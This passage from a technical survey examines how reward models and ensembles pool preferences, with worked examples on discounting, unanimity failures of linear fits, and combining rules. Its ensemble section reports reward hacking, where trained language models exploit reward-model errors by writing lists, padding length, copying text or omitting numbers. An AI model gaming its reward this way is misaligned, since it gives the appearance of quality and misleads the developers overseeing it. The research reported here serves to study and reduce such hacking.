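| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 2.635 |

With η = 0.9, the agent eventually adapts to the new preferences, and the original plan loses only 3% of its value.

### The economists' version

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study groups that choose a common stream of consumption, such as a household deciding how much to save. They prove that any weighted sum of individual values is biased towards the present if people with positive weight have different discount factors. If these factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away has an average weight of 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to model people who are impatient now but expect to be patient later.

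A developer might try to avoid the bias by averaging the rewards at each step and applying one intermediate discount factor, such as 0.7. The agent would then be consistent, but it could go against everyone's preferences. Suppose a change of plan adds 48 points now, subtracts 140 at the next step and adds 100 at the step after that.

| Discount factor | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48 − 126 + 81 = +3 |
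| 0.5 | 48 − 70 + 25 = +3 |
| 0.7 | 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 |

Jackson and Yariv show that whenever a group's discount factor differs from every member's, it is possible to construct a change that every member wants but that lowers the pooled reward. They conclude that if no two members have the same discount factor, a group utility that satisfies unanimity and is consistent over time must be dictatorial. Majority voting doesn't help, because three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 can produce a Condorcet cycle over three streams of consumption.

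Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this argument runs together three properties:

- Time consistency: the plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- Time invariance: tomorrow's preferences about what happens a given number of steps ahead are the same as today's.
- Stationarity: today's ranking of two futures stays the same if both are delayed by one step.

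Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A person with a constant discount factor has all three, so we can't tell from that person's choices which ones a group ought to keep. A group that gives weight to people with different discount factors can't have stationarity, but it can have time consistency if it gives up time invariance. Millner and Heal prove that, for weighted sums whose weights depend only on the date, time consistency requires each person's weight to shrink in proportion to their discount factor, which is the same update as Pitis's. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) also finds that a group's preferences can be consistent without being stationary.

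In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment, people chose payments on behalf of groups with assigned discount factors. Three quarters of these people showed a bias towards the present, and less than 2% were consistent. But as Millner and Heal point out, nobody had to return to an earlier plan and decide whether to continue it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against stationarity but provides little evidence about time consistency.

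Millner and Heal defend the shrinking weights with a story about twins. Impatient Ada and patient Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of hers. A planner who still gave the twins equal weight would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which most people would consider unfair.

This defence works best when the same people are present throughout and there is a natural starting date. An agent doing one task for a fixed group meets these conditions fairly well, but a household robot that serves a family for decades does not. Children born later would have reason to object to weights determined by their parents' patience.

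### Goals that need a memory anyway

A pooled reward may have to depend on the past even when everyone has the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, in this case, a Markovian reward can reproduce a pooled ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the individual rewards. This rules out maximising the lowest individual total and giving one person's reward strict priority over another's, except in trivial cases.

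An example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) shows why. The first step gives four points to one of two people at random, and the agent then chooses who gets another four. If the goal is to maximise the lower of the two people's totals, an agent that remembers the first step always achieves 4. An agent without that memory chooses the wrong person half the time and averages 2. Rewarding the agent at each step with the lower of the two individual rewards would be Markovian, but it would change the goal, since that reward is always zero here whichever person the agent chooses.

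Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If only the best policy matters, and it is deterministic and does not depend on the past, some Markovian reward always makes it optimal. They consider getting only the best policy right too weak a standard because training rarely finds that policy in a complex task.

Vamplew and Foale also identify a practical problem: an agent that needs running totals must keep receiving rewards after training. A robot may have learned with thermal cameras and motion sensors that its users don't have. A learned reward model can replace these sensors, but in the example it would predict two points for each person at the first step, which doesn't show who received the four points. The record in Pitis's repair is easier to keep because it depends on discount factors, not rewards.

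### Single responses and long tasks

Time preferences hardly matter when a reward model scores single responses. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes preference-based training as a one-step task, which needs no discount factor. If an annotator dislikes waiting for a long answer, the score for the whole response can reflect that. Developers can still discount within a response. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this shortened models' reasoning without reducing accuracy on average, though discounting too strongly could reduce it.

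For agents, the conflict arises when people discount a task's outcomes differently and the agent can reconsider its plan mid-task. Current training methods mostly avoid it. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, gives the agent one undiscounted reward when the task ends. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) allows a separate discount factor for each objective in its formal model, but its rewards for accuracy and for efficient tool use also arrive only at the end.

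When developers do discount rewards across steps, they generally choose the factor that trains the best agent:

- Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, reward an agent after each turn for the progress it has made. Discounting these rewards made the agents finish sooner but fail more of the hard tasks, and a factor of 1 worked better for all three sizes of model.
- In *GEM* (2025), lower factors taught a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50 in fewer turns, close to the best possible strategy.
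- In *Kevin* (2025), a model that repeatedly improves code for graphics processors did better over eight turns with a factor of 0.4 than with 0.8.

None of these factors represents anybody's patience. Using one factor for all objectives keeps the agent consistent but ignores any differences in how much people care about the future.

Pitis extends the impossibility theorem to policies that choose at random by Luce's rule, including language models, though this part of the argument rests more on common practice than on axioms. The repair should be fairly easy to build into a language-model agent, because such an agent usually sees a transcript of its earlier steps and can already tell how much time has passed. But to set the weights, a developer would have to ask people to compare sequences of outcomes that arrive at different times, rather than pairs of finished answers.

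## What is lost when one trained model has to represent everyone?

A trained reward model can score one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. The theorem that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda score rules this out only if training can change one response's score without affecting any other. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so adjusting them to fit a comparison of two responses also changes the scores of other responses.

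Without this effect, a reward model couldn't score responses that no annotator has seen. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) leaves the effect out of its theory so that any fault it finds is due to the pooling alone. Researchers who include the effect have mostly studied linear scores.

If the reward model can assign any score to each response, pooling preserves unanimous preferences. Suppose everyone prefers y to z, and training compares all pairs equally often. Anyone who ranks z above a third response also ranks y above it, so y does at least as well as z against every other response. Since y also wins every comparison with z, it has a higher Borda score and therefore a higher reward.

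### A linear model that penalises what everyone likes

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calls its framework linear social choice. Each response has a list of numerical features, and each annotator has a weight for each feature. An annotator's score for a response is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The reward model scores responses the same way, but with one set of weights for everybody. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only the linear head on top of it.

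For example, let the features be detail and friendliness. Annotators 1 and 2 give both a weight of 1. Annotator 3 gives friendliness a weight of 1 and detail a weight of −1. Everyone always picks the response they score higher, and every pair appears equally often in training.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendliness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Score from annotators 1 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
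| Score from annotator 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bradley–Terry fit, free scores | 1.51 | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Bradley–Terry fit, linear scores | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Mean of the annotators' scores | 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.1 |

D is a slightly friendlier version of C, and all three annotators prefer it. The linear fit ranks it below C.

The reason is easier to see if we first leave D out. Two thirds of the votes favour A over B, A over C and B over C, and the best free scores are evenly spaced at 0.94, 0.47 and 0. A linear model can match these exactly. B differs from C only by one unit of detail, so detail must be worth 0.47 points per unit. A's three units would then be worth 1.40 points, which is 0.47 too many. Only friendliness can offset the excess, so its weight must be −0.47. The model penalises friendliness because two out of three annotators favour the more detailed answer whether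 the gap is large or small, so the votes don't show that A is far more detailed than B.

Adding D provides evidence that everyone likes friendliness. But C and D differ by only a tenth of a unit, so changing the weight of friendliness affects this comparison much less than those involving A. The best weights become 0.32 for detail and −0.10 for friendliness. This model would score a version of C with five units of friendliness half a point lower than C, although every annotator would score it five points higher.

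The failure depends on the annotators being decisive. If they instead chose probabilistically, following the Bradley–Terry model with the scores in the table, the fit to A, B and C would give friendliness a weight of about +0.46, because the vote shares would partly reflect the size of each score gap.

### The theorem

Ge and colleagues prove that such failures extend beyond the Bradley–Terry model. They consider any training loss that is convex, never falls as the model's error on a comparison grows, and is lower for some correct answer than for a tie. The logistic loss and most common alternatives meet these conditions. For every such loss, there are responses and annotators for which the best linear fit violates unanimity.

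The fit can also violate majority consistency, which requires training to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair if the model can produce one. In the example, the majority's ranking is A, B, D, C. The model could produce it with weights of 1 and 1, but the fit puts C above D.

The proof assumes that every annotator supplies a complete ranking, so more data from the same people on the same responses would not help. It uses three responses, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. The copy of c has slightly less of the first feature than c and slightly more of the second, and every annotator is supposed to prefer the copy. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof contains a wrong weight vector. The printed weights for the majority are 1 and 1, but the copy loses more of the first feature than it gains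 of the second, so the majority would prefer c and there would be no unanimous preference to violate. If the gain is half the loss, weights of 1 and 4 produce the intended ranking, and the theorem still holds.

How much this matters depends partly on who or what the annotators are. Thousands of people rarely all agree. But in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) also treat written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as voters. Three principles will often agree, and when they do, a reward model is hard to defend if it gives the higher score to the less helpful, less honest and more harmful of two answers.

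### Averaging the weights instead

The last row of the table keeps the unanimous preference for D, as any weighted average of scores must. Averaging the annotators' linear scores is the same as averaging their weights, which gives 1/3 for detail and 1 for friendliness. The average is therefore also linear, so a developer can use it to score new responses, and it will preserve any unanimous preferences among them.

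However, averaging protects only the preferences in the fitted models. If an annotator's model gets a comparison wrong, the average may too. Under the assumptions of *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, one comparison per person identifies the average weights, so a developer doesn't need to fit a model to each person.

None of these papers settles whether conditional indifference survives a linear fit. A linear score can represent the property only if its features include combinations such as "friendliness of a wrong answer". Suppose A, B and C are all wrong answers, and nobody cares how friendly a wrong answer is. If the annotators still disagree about detail as before, the votes and the fitted weights are unchanged. The model then subtracts 0.47 points per unit of friendliness, although everyone is indifferent to it. So the fit can lose the property, while averaging the annotators'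 weights would keep it.

The linear model, by contrast, guarantees additive separability because it cannot represent anything else. In an earlier example, an unrestricted fit made the preferred length of an answer depend on whether the answer was correct. Restricting the model to a sum of terms prevents that dependence but makes the failure discussed here possible.

### Majority votes and linear scores

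Ge and colleagues also consider a loss that counts only disagreements with the majority. This loss satisfies majority consistency but not unanimity. They prove that a rule whose output must be linear cannot guarantee unanimity if it uses only the direction of each majority.

The proof uses four features and nine responses. Eight of the responses are extreme, with a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. The ninth is a compromise, with 0.2 on all four. Each of five voters ranks some extreme response first and the compromise second, so the compromise beats every other response by majority. But it can never have the highest linear score. Its score is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always less than the largest absolute value among the weights, and one of the extreme responses has that larger score.

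Some extreme response must therefore rank above the compromise. For each extreme response, Ge and colleagues construct a set of votes with the same majorities in which nobody prefers that response to the compromise. A rule that uses only the majorities produces the same ranking for both sets of votes, so it will sometimes rank an extreme response above the compromise even though nobody prefers it.

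This limits the appeal of Xiao and colleagues' proposal to train on majority labels. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the method satisfies unanimity and majority consistency on the assumption that the reward model is unrestricted.

Ge and colleagues' solution fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the remaining response with the most majority wins, among those that some linear model could rank there without violating a unanimous preference. This satisfies both requirements, but it requires solving a separate optimisation problem for each response tried in each place. It also assumes that every annotator's ranking is linear in the same features. If no linear model respects all the unanimous preferences, the method returns no ranking.

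### Balancing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training and change the data. The difference between two responses' features is a vector. In the example, this vector is long for A and C and very short for D and C, which is why the first comparison matters so much more. They prove that if the vectors all have the same length and cover all directions evenly, the best linear fit satisfies unanimity, even for pairs that are not in the data. This requires at least two annotators whose weights point in different directions.

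With the logistic loss, adding up the arrows weighted by the best-fitting model's predicted win rates gives the same total as weighting them by the actual vote shares. If the arrows are spread evenly, the first total points in the direction of the model's weights. The second total is the sum of one arrow per annotator, all of the same length, each pointing in the direction of that annotator's weights. The fitted weights therefore point in the same direction as the average of the annotators' weights once these are scaled to the same size. In the example, the three annotators' weights are already the same size, so balanced data would make friendliness three times as important as detail, as in the average.

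This also shows why majority consistency still fails, since an average need not side with the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, it requires the model to follow the first group on every comparison, and to switch entirely to the second if a few people change sides.

Both conditions on the data matter. Unanimity can fail despite evenly spread directions if the arrows are longer in some directions than in others. A developer can correct for differences in length by rescaling each arrow during training. Getting evenly spread directions is harder, because language-model features have hundreds of dimensions or more, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough.

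### Allowing exceptions to the linear score

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and ask how far the scores have to depart from a linear model to satisfy the requirements. They add a correction, called slack, to each response:

r(y) = linear score of y + slack of y.

The method finds the smallest total absolute slack for which every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible hold by at least a margin η. If the majority preferences form a cycle, it drops enough of them to break the cycle, but never drops a unanimous preference. The weights must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights of a linear model that ranks the pairs correctly could satisfy any margin.

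For m responses, the total slack never has to exceed about ηm²/4, and some cases need at least half of that. The slack needed in a given case is more informative than this upper bound, because setting all the weights to zero and spacing the responses evenly by slack alone already achieves the bound. In the example with A, B, C and D, weights of 1 and 1 satisfy every constraint without slack for any margin up to 0.1. A linear model could therefore have represented every unanimous and majority preference in that example, so the failure came from the training loss.

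Slack is specific to particular responses, so it can't be used to score new ones. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes the linear part for each comparison that it gets wrong, or gets right by less than the margin. The total slack then stays below (η + Δ√d)m²/4 however large the penalty is, where d is the number of features and Δ is the largest distance between two compared responses.

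The test of the linear part used data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 groups and 768 features per statement.

| Share of preferences reversed | Linear Bradley–Terry fit | Second slack method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

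The paper describes the improvement as a 16.12% reduction, but the error rate fell by 16.12 percentage points, which is about 92% of the original errors. These figures measure how well each method fits the rankings it was trained on. With 768 adjustable weights and at most 3,000 pairs per trial, a method that directly minimizes reversals could do well partly by overfitting. The first row still shows that ordinary training reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences, even though they were in its training data.

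### Penalties

Developers usually add penalties to training, and the effect depends on what each one penalises. Limiting the size of the reward model's weights can cause a violation even with a single annotator. In an example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy, an annotator gives two features weights of 0.5 and 1. Response A has one more unit of the first feature than response B, while C has 0.1 less of the first and 0.1 more of the second than B. The annotator therefore ranks C above B. But if the squares of the fitted weights must sum to 1, the best fit puts almost all the weight on the first feature, because A differs from the other two mainly in that feature, and so ranks B above C. Disagreement between annotators has a similar effect even without an explicit limit, because large weights make the model very wrong about one side's votes.

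*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that penalizing departures from the reference policy improves the properties of the von Neumann winner (also called a maximal lottery), while the Borda rule still fails important requirements under the same penalty. The paper treats this as an argument for using methods such as Nash learning instead of standard RLHF.

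One such improvement concerns monotonicity, which requires that a response not lose probability when it gains support. Maximal lotteries can violate it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by equal margins, so each has a probability of a third. If A's margin over B doubles, C's probability rises to a half and A's falls to a quarter, because C beats A. Holliday and colleagues prove that Nash learning violates monotonicity exactly when its penalty is weaker than a certain bound. Direct preference optimisation satisfies monotonicity at any penalty strength, so Nash learning does not always compare favourably with it. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports that Nash learning with a Kullback–Leibler penalty also satisfies a modified form of unanimity, but that such guarantees depend on the choice of penalty.

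Holliday and colleagues assume that the probability of each response can be set freely. Their results therefore show how a penalty affects the pooling rule, but not whether the penalty preserves unanimity when a network makes those probabilities depend on each other.

### Networks that learn their features

Developers often train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights. A network flexible enough to score A, B, C and D separately would rank D above C, which removes the failure in the example. But Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable bounds on its parameters.

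They use up the model's flexibility by including enough disputed responses to determine the best scores almost completely. They then add a near-copy of one response, which everyone prefers to the original but the model ranks lower. The construction takes eight responses for a polynomial of degree two, 27 for a network with two hidden units, and about 1.5 million for one with 100. Smaller examples may exist. They prove only that every such model fails on some dataset, not that a large network will fail on a typical one. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

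A very large network might come close to giving each training response its own score. The Borda argument would then apply, and unanimous preferences among those responses would survive pooling. The argument does not cover new responses, because their scores depend on what the network has learned from the training responses.

Richer features also reveal more disagreement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the avoidable part of the training loss into two terms. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from vote shares that no single set of scores can reproduce. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with two thirds of the votes. If the features don't distinguish two of the responses, those two must receive the same score. Features that distinguish all three remove that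 error, but no set of scores can fit the full cycle they reveal.

In experiments on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the first term fell and the second rose as the number of features grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number. With unlimited data and a flexible enough final layer, extra features cannot increase the lowest achievable loss, because the layer's output need not depend on them. The rise must therefore come from limits in the data, the final layer or the training. Dong and colleagues also prove that training the features and the scores together is not guaranteed to reduce either term at each step.

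A low loss does not guarantee unanimity either. In the four-response example, the linear fit has the lowest loss any linear model can achieve, yet it still ranks C above D. A developer who trains a full network can check for this by setting aside pairs on which all annotators agreed and counting how many the model reverses.

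## What do ensembles of separately trained reward models preserve?

Developers train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons mainly to limit reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. If only one member makes a particular error, the others can correct for it.

Unanimity here applies to the reward models rather than the annotators. If every model scores one response above another, the combined score must do so too, even if all the models are wrong.

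### The combining rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty. Later papers added others:

- Mean: the average of the members' scores.
- Median: the middle score.
- Minimum: the lowest score any member gives.
- Variance penalty: the mean minus λ times the variance of the members' scores, where λ sets how much disagreement counts. A variant subtracts the standard deviation instead.
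- Transformed sum: each score passes through a curve that flattens out for high scores, and the developer adds the results.
- Averaged weights: the score from one network whose parameters are the averages of the members' parameters.

### Unanimity

The mean, the median, the minimum and the transformed sum all preserve unanimity, because each rises when every member's score rises. For example, if every member scores response A above response B, the member that gives A its lowest score gives B an even lower one, so B has the lower minimum.

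A variance penalty can break unanimity. Suppose two models score A at 2 and 10, and both score B at 1, so both prefer A. The mean for A is 6 and the variance is 16, so with λ = 1 the combined score is −10 for A and 1 for B. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in Coste and colleagues' tests of choosing among sampled answers, A scores −2 and still ranks below B. The same reversal can happen with a smaller λ if the models disagree more. With λ = 0.1, A ranks below B once the second model scores A above about 24.

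The penalty grows with the square of the disagreement and the mean only in proportion to it, so raising one member's score can lower the combined score. With λ = 0.5, this happens once that score is more than one point above the mean. Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models typically differed by about two points, so gaps of this size are not unusual.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean is safer, but it can still reverse a unanimous preference. If four members score A at 0 and a fifth scores it at 5, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so A's pooled score is −1. If all five score B at −0.5, B's pooled score is −0.5 and B wins, although every member prefers A.

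One could defend this result by arguing that a response on which members disagree strongly may be unlike anything in their training data, so even the lowest of their scores may be too high. A developer who accepts this argument trusts the members' disagreement more than a ranking they all share.

Averaging weights doesn't guarantee unanimity either. Suppose two tiny networks each multiply an answer's correctness by one parameter and the result by another. If the parameters are 3 and 1 in the first network and −1 and −5 in the second, correctness is worth 3 points in the first and 5 in the second. The averaged parameters are 1 and −2, so the merged network subtracts 2 points for correctness.

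Real reward models avoid such extreme cases if they start from the same pretrained network and stay close to it. A network's score is approximately linear in small parameter changes, so averaging weights gives nearly the same result as averaging scores. Unanimity then survives approximately, except perhaps when the members' preferences are very weak.

### Additive separability

Suppose three ensemble members each score an answer by adding a term for correctness and a term for style. Correctness and plain style raise the score in all three, but by different amounts. The table uses λ = 1 for the variance penalty and a reference score of 3 for the transformed sum, whose formula follows.

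| | Correct plain | Correct ornate | Wrong plain | Wrong ornate | Gain from plain style if correct | Gain if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Member 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Minimum | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Variance penalty | 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
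| Transformed sum | −0.4 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −6.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Only the mean gives plain style the same value in both cases. The median and the minimum take their scores from different members as the answer changes, and those members give style different values.

Taking the minimum can even reverse a preference. Suppose one member scores correct answers at 5 if long and 4 if short, and wrong answers at 1 if long and 0 if short. Another scores every long answer at 2 and every short one at 3. The minimum for correct answers is then 2 if long and 3 if short, and for wrong answers 1 if long and 0 if short. Short answers score higher when correct and long answers score higher when wrong, so ordinal separability is lost too.

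With a variance penalty, the trouble comes from the way variances add up. If member i's score is aᵢ + bᵢ, with one term per feature, the variance across members is

Var(a) + Var(b) + 2 Cov(a, b).

The covariance depends on both features at once. It is zero for every answer only if the members' disagreements about one feature are unrelated to their disagreements about the other.

Averaging weights can also create a dependence between features that neither network had. Suppose two networks each compute two quantities and multiply them, as parts of a transformer do, to get a score. In one network, the first quantity is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second is always 1, so the score depends only on correctness. In the other, the first quantity is always 1, and the second is 1 for plain style and 0 for ornate, so the score depends only on style. In the merged network, each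 quantity is either 1 or 0.5, so plain style adds 0.5 to the score of a correct answer but only 0.25 to that of a wrong one.

### The arbitrary zero point

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a Bradley–Terry model's scores, so each ensemble member may add a different constant offset to all its scores for a prompt.

An offset to one model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how the mean ranks the responses, because it raises or lowers all their combined scores equally. It can change the ranking under the minimum. Suppose model 1 scores A at 3 and B at 1, while model 2 scores A at 2 and B at 3. The minimum is 2 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks higher. Subtracting five points from both of model 2's scores makes them −3 for A and −2 for B. These are now the minimums, so B ranks higher. The same offset also reverses the ranking under a variance penalty with λ = 1, where A's score falls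 from 2.25 to −9 and B's falls from 1 to −2.75.

Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and the minimum "meaningless" when members have different offsets. They add a small training penalty proportional to the square of r(y⁺) + r(y⁻) for each comparison, which pulls the midpoint of the two scores towards zero. This should give the members similar zero points because they all train on the same pairs. It would work less well if each member modelled a different annotator and the annotators had judged different responses. Coste and colleagues don't mention such a correction.

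*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that even when all the models are put on a common overall scale, their offsets can still vary from prompt to prompt. These offsets increase the measured disagreement even when the models agree perfectly on how much better one response is than another.

### Adding transformed scores

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, remove the offset by comparing each response with a reference response to the same prompt. With σ as the logistic function, the combined score is

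Σ log σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(reference)).

Each term is the log probability that the response beats the reference according to model i. If the models' judgments are independent given the prompt and response, the sum is the log probability that the response beats the reference according to every model.

In Wang and colleagues' example, one model measures helpfulness and another harmlessness. One response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each measure. Another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. The two responses' raw scores have the same total, but the first has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both measures and the second about 45%, so the transformed sum is higher for the balanced response.

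The transformation destroys additive separability even for a single model, because a bonus for plain style adds less when an answer already scores well. The choice of reference also affects which response wins. If the reference for the first property were five points worse, both responses would almost certainly beat it, and the response with 99% on the second property would win. Wang and colleagues deliberately use references in place of weights.

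They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and counted a response as a success only if it beat the original model's median on both. Summing the transformed scores worked better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Applying the curve without subtracting a reference score gave worse results than using raw scores.

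These models measured different properties, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble all estimate the same judgment, so the independence assumption is doubtful there. Summing the transformed scores of five identical members would give five times one member's score, which would only strengthen the optimisation.

### The early experiments

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. A much larger "gold" reward model labelled the training data and graded the results in place of humans. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

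With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles beat the average single model's final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the mean still led to over-optimisation, where the gold score eventually fell as the ensemble's score rose, but taking the minimum or penalising variance prevented this. Even so, answers chosen with each of the three rules beat those chosen by single models at almost the same rate, about 58% of the time.

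In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalising variance between its members reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, which hurt performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On a summarisation task with the largest models, best-of-n answers chosen by the mean score of separately pretrained models beat the original policy's answers 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% when the models shared their pretraining and 85.3% for an average single model. The mean usually performed as well, or nearly as well, as any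 other rule for combining scores.

They also found five forms of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent:

- An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied longer passages from the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
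- The factual summaries also left out numbers.

All members rewarded these habits, so their disagreement gave no warning. Far from the training data, they extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

### Averaging weights in practice

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the weights of reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different settings. The merged model needs no more computing resources to run than one of the original models. On summaries unlike the training data, it was about as accurate as averaging the original models' scores, and often slightly more accurate.

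The paper explains the advantage with a simplified network in which a lower layer detects features and an upper layer uses them. Each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs makes the feature's contribution proportional to p, while averaging the weights of each layer makes it proportional to p². A feature learned in 90% of runs therefore contributes nine times as much as one learned in 10% under score averaging, and 81 times as much under weight averaging. Weight averaging thus suppresses what only a few runs have learned, such as mistakes memorised from wrong labels. When Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong ones than the score-averaged ensemble did.

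A policy trained with the merged model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons judged by a larger language model. The experiments compared merging models with averaging their scores only for ensembles of two, because larger ensembles require more resources.

The same algebra implies that merging does not reduce a bias that every run learns. Such a bias has p = 1 and keeps its full weight, while anything that fewer runs learn shrinks. Merging also requires shared pretraining, but Eisenstein and colleagues found the most varied errors among networks that were pretrained separately.

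### Shared errors

The effect of shared errors on the mean has a simple formula. If each of n members has errors with variance s², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

s² · [1/n + (1 − 1/n) · ρ].

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and no number of models can bring it below 50%. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

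If n reward models have equal offsets, their average disagreement is s² · (1 − 1/n) · (1 − ρ), where s² is the variance of each model's error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two models. As ρ rises, the models disagree less but the error of their mean grows, so a variance penalty becomes less useful as the ensemble becomes less reliable.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a developer cannot detect a shared error from the members' scores alone. If all members add two points for lists, their scores are the same as if lists really were two points better. To tell the difference, the developer needs outside evidence, such as answers that a program can check.

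In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) extend the result to the trained policy. If the members' errors are unbiased, the policy's performance approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the members share a bias, the policy's performance approaches that of a policy trained on the biased reward.

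### Recent results

By 2025, ensembles had become a standard baseline for newer methods. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), for example, compares its method with three ways of combining the scores of five reward models (the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty) and with a single model made by averaging the weights of six. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) includes a baseline that takes the lowest score from several output heads on one network.

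Sharing most of a network reduces the compute an ensemble needs. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three heads on one network reduced over-optimisation compared with a single reward model. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that also adapted the network's internal layers resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. That fits the theory, since members that share more of their network probably share more of their errors.

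Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with checkable answers. A small language model produced 32 answers to each problem, and each rule chose one of them.

| Rule for five models | Chosen answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Variance-based penalty | 10.8% |

No pooling rule was clearly better than the mean on the 120 test problems. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average. The language model solved the problems only about 3% of the time, so the test gives little evidence about stronger models.

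Merging reward models has not solved the problem of shared bias either. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a weight-averaged reward model still scored biased responses above unbiased ones, and reinforcement learning against it made biased responses more common.

### What follows for structure

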